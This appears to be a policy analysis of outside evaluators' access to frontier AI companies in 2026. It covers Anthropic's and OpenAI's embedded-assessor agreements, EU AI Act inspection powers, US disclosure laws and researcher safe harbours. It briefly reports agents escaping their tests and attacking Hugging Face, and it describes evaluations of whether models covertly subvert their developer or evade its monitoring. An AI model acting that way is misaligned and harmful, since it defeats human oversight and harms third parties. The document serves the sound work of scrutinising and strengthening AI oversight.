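METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the compromises this took. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without a public announcement. It challenged only some of the redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report gives readers little help in judging which company was most careless.

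After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigated inside OpenAI. They first had two days on site and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

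### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. As a precedent, Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other companies.

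Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a promise of independent assessment.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who controlled the reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the details of a training method may explain why a model learned to deceive, but they would also help a rival copy the method.

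### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the other two conditions as sufficient access, including to how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish.

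Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of that information, but the evaluators can publicly criticise the redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier.

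The table compares the three partnerships Anthropic named. A dash means the announcements and news reports cited in this section do not give the term.

| Term | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Third | First | – |
| Staff | Six | – | – |
| Duration | – | – | – |
| Access | Office, company laptops and internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's; model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on intended behaviour |
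| Talks with employees | Employees may share what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, outside the excluded subjects | – | – |
| Say over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic must approve | More limited rights than METR's |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | – | – |
| Payment to the evaluator | None | – | – |
| Activations or other internals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

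SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access after the current report. Accenture, a consultancy, works through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

The METR terms may rule out raw activations, because model architecture is off limits and anyone who sees an activation can count its numbers to learn the model's width. A tool that returns only descriptions, such as the activation verbalizer, would avoid this problem. METR might be able to use the verbalizer if Anthropic's risk teams still do, but neither Infobae nor NDTV reports whether METR can.

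UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team. Having the researchers work on company laptops should keep material off METR's own computers. This matters because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

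### What METR could tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced published findings, though not yet under the October terms. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study was separate from the eight-week inquiry into accidents in Irregular's tests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the study was also separate from Amodei's pledge and began well before it.

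METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included.

Outsiders can check little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions depend on hidden material.

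Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and make the risks worse. His argument is reasonable if METR is right about the speed-up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them were justified by safety alone.

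Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration study, but the October terms it described for the new METR team limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. The study's heavy redactions therefore don't show how the new terms will work. METR's first report under those terms should show whether the categories are as narrow as Anthropic says.

Even with these limits, METR learned more than readers of Anthropic's public report could. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement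 was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a point that affects the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's review of the February report also seems to have had some effect, since METR (2026) published an updated version in May that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text.

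### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors would get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

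| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Staff | Six | – | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person | – |
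| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning traces; selected tests and transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Talks with employees | People OpenAI selects; others on request | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
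| Say over publication | Two reports; formal confirmation needed for some information from staff | – | Transluce controls its report, but can publish nothing about internal-only models | Goodfire will publish findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Non-public information | – |
| Payment to the evaluator | – | None | None; OpenAI pays for computing | – |
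| Activations or other internals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The terms fall short of the minimum access Apollo asked for in May. Under that proposal, a company could refuse access only if it was unnecessary or an alternative worked as well. According to Mother Jones, the November agreement lets OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. These grounds are broader than Apollo's, since almost any useful detail about a frontier model is intellectual property.

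Apollo also works under an unusual rule about publishing what OpenAI staff tell it. If an engineer mentions in conversation that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or misquoting OpenAI. But evaluators usually question employees to learn what the documents leave out, and independent evidence for those things may not exist.

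METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities, designs its own experiments, and can sample answers from the run's checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR recommends assessing the alignment of a company's models, the company's ability to stop agents from causing harm unnoticed, and how much AI is accelerating the company's research. The OpenAI agreement covers the first two but not the third, which METR had just examined at Anthropic.

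Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

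The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in the Transluce agreement. If OpenAI withholds a model because it behaves badly, Transluce's findings about it stay private. This could easily happen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI had already decided not to release its next Astra model over safety worries. The committee would see such findings, but the public would learn only about models that OpenAI considered fit to release.

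Of the seven agreements, only Goodfire's explicitly covers a model's internals. Its researchers will use their own platform to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's staff can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. An evaluator who helps debug a model is also poorly placed to judge it afterwards, because she would be judging some of her own work. Goodfire's researchers may still find faults that nobody else could, but outsiders will learn of them only if Goodfire publishes them.

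### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Critics mostly object to the limits on talking with employees. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report. An employee with a complaint about the company would have good reason to stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

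Tomek Korbak is well placed to criticise the terms because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, who has since left the company, wrote that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Pravda.ru mostly rewrites NPR's report and is a weak source for his exact words, but the claim is consistent with what Transluce and Apollo say about their own terms.

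OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That seems fair about the tools and models, since few outsiders had ever sampled checkpoints from a frontier training run or read its monitoring records.

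The point about standards is weaker, because METR had already proposed terms on 14 October, a month before OpenAI's announcement. It proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could have adopted these terms or explained which it rejected.

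OpenAI's agreements are too short and too narrow to meet the standard Amodei described, which Altman said OpenAI would match. Amodei called for ongoing access and for evaluators who would check the company's practices in general, while OpenAI's assessors answer set questions, and at least two of them are working for a fixed period. Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict but welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considers all four evaluators good choices. Mother Jones is harsher. Its article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual points about access match the evaluators' own announcements.

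METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to the pledge. The six evaluators have internal tools similar to those of the risk teams, employees may speak to them as colleagues, and the company cannot veto their reports. Unlike employees, however, the evaluators may not know the model architecture.

### Whether six people are enough

Gyges argued in September that METR had too few people to check Anthropic. The table estimates how much labour each exercise involved, assuming five-day weeks and, for Apollo, six people working full time for all four months.

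| Exercise | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, on site at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days | Up to 3.6 |
| Attacks on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 2.5 | 11 weeks | 27.5 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 104 |

The blue team in the UK's auditing game still misjudged most of its five models after six person-weeks. The Hugging Face inquiry had even less time on site to study a very large number of records. Apollo's pilot had only four claims to examine and could do so in some detail. But Gyges's objection holds for the broader task in Amodei's pledge, because six people cannot follow everything that a frontier company trains and deploys.

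### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters raises doubts about independence. A company can favour evaluators it expects to be lenient, and those who hope to return the next year have a reason to be. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI also approves each person by name. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but it could use the same power to keep out a well-informed critic.

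Money is less of a problem for the nonprofits. Neither Transluce nor its staff are taking payment from OpenAI. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though it does accept free tokens from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need fees from the companies it assesses, but it still depends on them for access, which it cannot get elsewhere.

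Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may become a takeover target again, and a harsh public report could affect its price.

Gyges goes further and argues that METR is not meaningfully independent either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The comparison is fair, but the field is small, and barring everyone with friends at a frontier company would exclude many of the people able to do the work. METR's disagreement with Anthropic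 over the warning threshold also suggests that these ties have not silenced it.

His strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it by ending their agreement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss the examiners its regulator sends. METR could then tell the public that it had lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic and might deter it from ending the agreement. The "silent exit option" in the earlier pilot removed this deterrent. A company with nothing to hide would lose very little by promising a public notice whenever access ends.

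Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the agreements without piecing the terms together from blog posts and news stories. METR also has the right to say whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether METR's findings depended on what Anthropic removed. Such disclosures help readers judge how far to trust a report, but they cannot give an evaluator access that the company has refused.

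### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, but none of them appears to have announced embedded evaluators by late November 2026. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year, and METR lists both, along with Amazon, as companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. xAI has given METR access and tokens. Google's double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not place evaluators inside the company.

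## Who has a right to access

Anthropic can end METR's access by ending their agreement, and OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo Research may talk to. The law could take these choices away from the companies. People arguing about "access" often confuse three legal ideas: a regulator's power to demand access to a model, a developer's duty to submit to an audit, and a researcher's protection from lawsuits and account bans when she tests a model she can already use.

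Suppose a university researcher suspects that a closed model has a hidden trigger. A regulator's power helps her only if the regulator takes up her suspicion, and an audit duty helps only if the developer picks her as an auditor. Protection from lawsuits and bans lets her keep prompting the model, but she still can't see its activations.

### The European Commission's power to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of supervising companies that offer general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to check whether a company complies when its documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

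The European Commission can request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline. Companies that refuse face fines (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*) of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

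Article 92 does not mention weights or activations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists source code, weights, the model's hosting infrastructure, and access to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. That last item presumably covers reading activations and steering, though the regulation's article on access names neither. Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Apollo Research had asked in May for outside evaluators to have similar parity with employees, and the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in the autumn fall short of it.

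The Commission may also require a company to switch off logs of the Commission's use of the model, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This keeps the Commission's test questions out of training data. But it also takes away the company's means of spotting a stolen login or a test that has gone wrong, as some of AISI's tests did. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own logs.

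Outside experts may do the work on the Commission's behalf. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The contract criterion counts against many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out, but a company under investigation could cite it in an objection. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

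### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Only the regulator can request access under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. Evaluators chosen by the company get access through the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most capable models, companies should give evaluation teams "adequate access". Where appropriate, this includes "model activations, gradients, logits (or other forms of raw model outputs), chains-of-thought" and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version.

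An appendix extends this to independent external evaluators, subject to one of the code's security rules. On a plain reading, a signatory whose outside evaluators need activations has agreed to provide them. In practice, the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. It must consider the security risks of deeper access, but the code calls for suitable security measures in response. Evaluators who need confidential business information must agree to protect it, and the appendix does not list trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. However, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows OpenAI to withhold information to protect its intellectual property.

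The code also bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission.

A company is exempt from using outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a risk assessment, which requires among other things that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. Companies usually release new flagship models because they score higher, so few would qualify. The other is when the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models, so companies could use this second exemption often.

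*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to an expectation in the drafting of the code that external evaluators would get "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, under which companies give selected assessors access with strict security and confidentiality restrictions. The final text uses the word "adequate" instead of "non-restrictive".

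### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

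| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 24 August | Asked leading developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release |
| September | Said it was building its own secure test environments |
| 9 October | Convened its scientific panel, where the commissioner raised the incidents with escaped agents |
| October | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
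| 6 November | Sent both companies further questions |
| December | Prepared formal proceedings against both, which could slip to January |

The September entry comes from etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the October meeting. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the November questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* attributes the plans for proceedings to unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so four months after its powers began, the Commission had not publicly used its power to access a model.

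The European Commission's questions to companies have already shown the limits of relying on written answers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If a company has missed an incident, as Anthropic did in its first search, its answer to a questionnaire will miss it too.

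Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges companies to use external experts to test very capable models. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The explicit duty to use outsiders comes from the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A company that has not signed could argue that its own staff's tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show that they are not.

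The Commission may also lack authority over dangerous models that companies keep internal, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most. Some legal experts told Punto Informatico that the Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

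The Commission also needs staff who can use the access it demands. When the code was published in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They recommended following the recruitment example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce. Companies give the UK institute access voluntarily, partly because they benefit from its technical help. The Commission has strong legal powers but apparently had not yet used them to test any company's model.

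### Disclosure and access in the United States

In October 2023, a US executive order used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to give the safety test results for their models to the Department of Commerce (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*). The government received the results but had no right to rerun the tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

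California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also relies on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. In the model reports, they must describe how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that gave no outside evaluators access could therefore comply by disclosing that. The law may still create some pressure, because readers can compare what companies disclose. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

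Two Californian bills dealt with auditors more directly, though neither, as introduced in 2025, would have let an auditor demand access. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and as an incentive it gave developers a legal defence if they were sued over harm the model had caused. A certifying body could have made access a condition of certification, but developers could have chosen not to seek it. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct, which would have helped companies and regulators choose an auditor.

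The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an evaluator who is refused access cannot sue a company over its promise of independent assessment.

### Protection for researchers who belong to no evaluator

Most academics will never work for METR or a regulator. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists the legal claims they may face for studying a company's commercial model: copyright infringement, breach of contract and getting around technical controls. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against hacking, but independent researchers still fear it.

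*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to people who do research in good faith and report weaknesses responsibly. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this work, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The technical safe harbour matters more in everyday work, as the Canadian team that tuned GPT-4o mini found when OpenAI flagged its account.

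One objection is that criminals can claim to be researchers, and their requests look much the same. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a trusted third party, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance. The company would then know which accounts not to suspend and could hold the third party responsible for its choices. A company could also agree to restore accounts quickly after an appeal, which would take little effort and protect people who have no institution to vouch for them.

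With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that few had adequate appeals processes and that existing safe harbours might be too weak to stop legal risk from discouraging research. Two years later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programmes still did not exempt researchers from the companies' usage policies.

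A safe harbour protects only the use of access a researcher already has. Even with full legal protection, she could not get logprobs from GPT-6 Astra or look at its activations.

### An independent mediator

An unaffiliated researcher who wants deeper access must currently apply to the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that developers can therefore favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. They recommend that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent mediator.

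The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already contains a scheme of this kind. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. It works like this:

1. The researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, can keep the data secure and will publish her findings free of charge.
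3. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a request that it has to answer.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can object that it does not have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative.

The platform can dispute the form of access, but the regulator decides who gets it. The scheme also covers some AI products directly. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two groups that investigate algorithms, used it to ask Microsoft for data, including data on public use of its Copilot assistant. Such data can show how people use a model, but not how the model works. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the EU's definition of a researcher may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy, and these are often the groups that study a technology's social effects.

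A version for closed models would be harder to run. A platform can export a file of posts, but a developer has to run the model to produce activations, and somebody has to check that the results don't reveal the weights. The computing need not cost much. At the estimated enclave cost of $50 per million tokens, a $10,000 grant would pay for 200 million tokens, far more than most studies need. The mediator would spend more on engineers to maintain the interface and on reviewers who can judge what an experiment would reveal.

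### Should a neutral body or the developer decide?

One argument for letting a neutral body decide who gets access is that companies have a conflict of interest. A finding that a model deceives its users can delay a release or lower the company's value, so the company is badly placed to choose who looks for such problems. Academics also lose out when access depends on contacts. A Slack message to OpenAI's staff was reportedly enough to get GPT-4's base model. Public money would let researchers study questions that no company wants to fund. Some commenters to NTIA wanted the government to mandate access. Others proposed a secure research API with levels of access based on trust, linked to the National AI Research Resource, a US public programme that gives academics computing power.

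Developers reply that they carry the risk. If a researcher leaks a training method, the company loses its lead, but the mediator is unaffected. If she misuses a helpful-only model, the victims will sue the company. They also argue that their engineers know best what an output reveals. A panel of outside academics might approve the release of 10,000 pairs of layer inputs and outputs without realising that these are enough to copy the layer. Every extra organisation that holds credentials or confidential results is also another target for thieves. NTIA accepted that these security risks, along with risks to people's private data, justify vetting researchers and limiting their access.

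This is a strong argument for letting developers set security conditions, but a weaker one for letting them choose the researchers and the questions, because developers do not carry all the risk. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company, and a model that helped someone make a weapon would harm people who had never agreed to its release. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, told NTIA that auditors should be able to do whatever a thief could do with a stolen model. A company that lets only its own staff do such testing is also judging the risk to everyone else.

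The Digital Services Act divides the decision this way, as does the Commission's regulation on inspections, which lets a company object to an expert but not veto the appointment. For closed models, a developer could run every approved experiment on its own machines and refuse to release an output that would expose its weights, as long as it explained the refusal to the mediator. The mediator would need its own technical staff to tell a real security objection from a pretext. It should also start with the forms of access that carry the least risk, such as raw reasoning traces, logprobs and a fixed menu of analyses, for which the developer's argument about theft is weakest.
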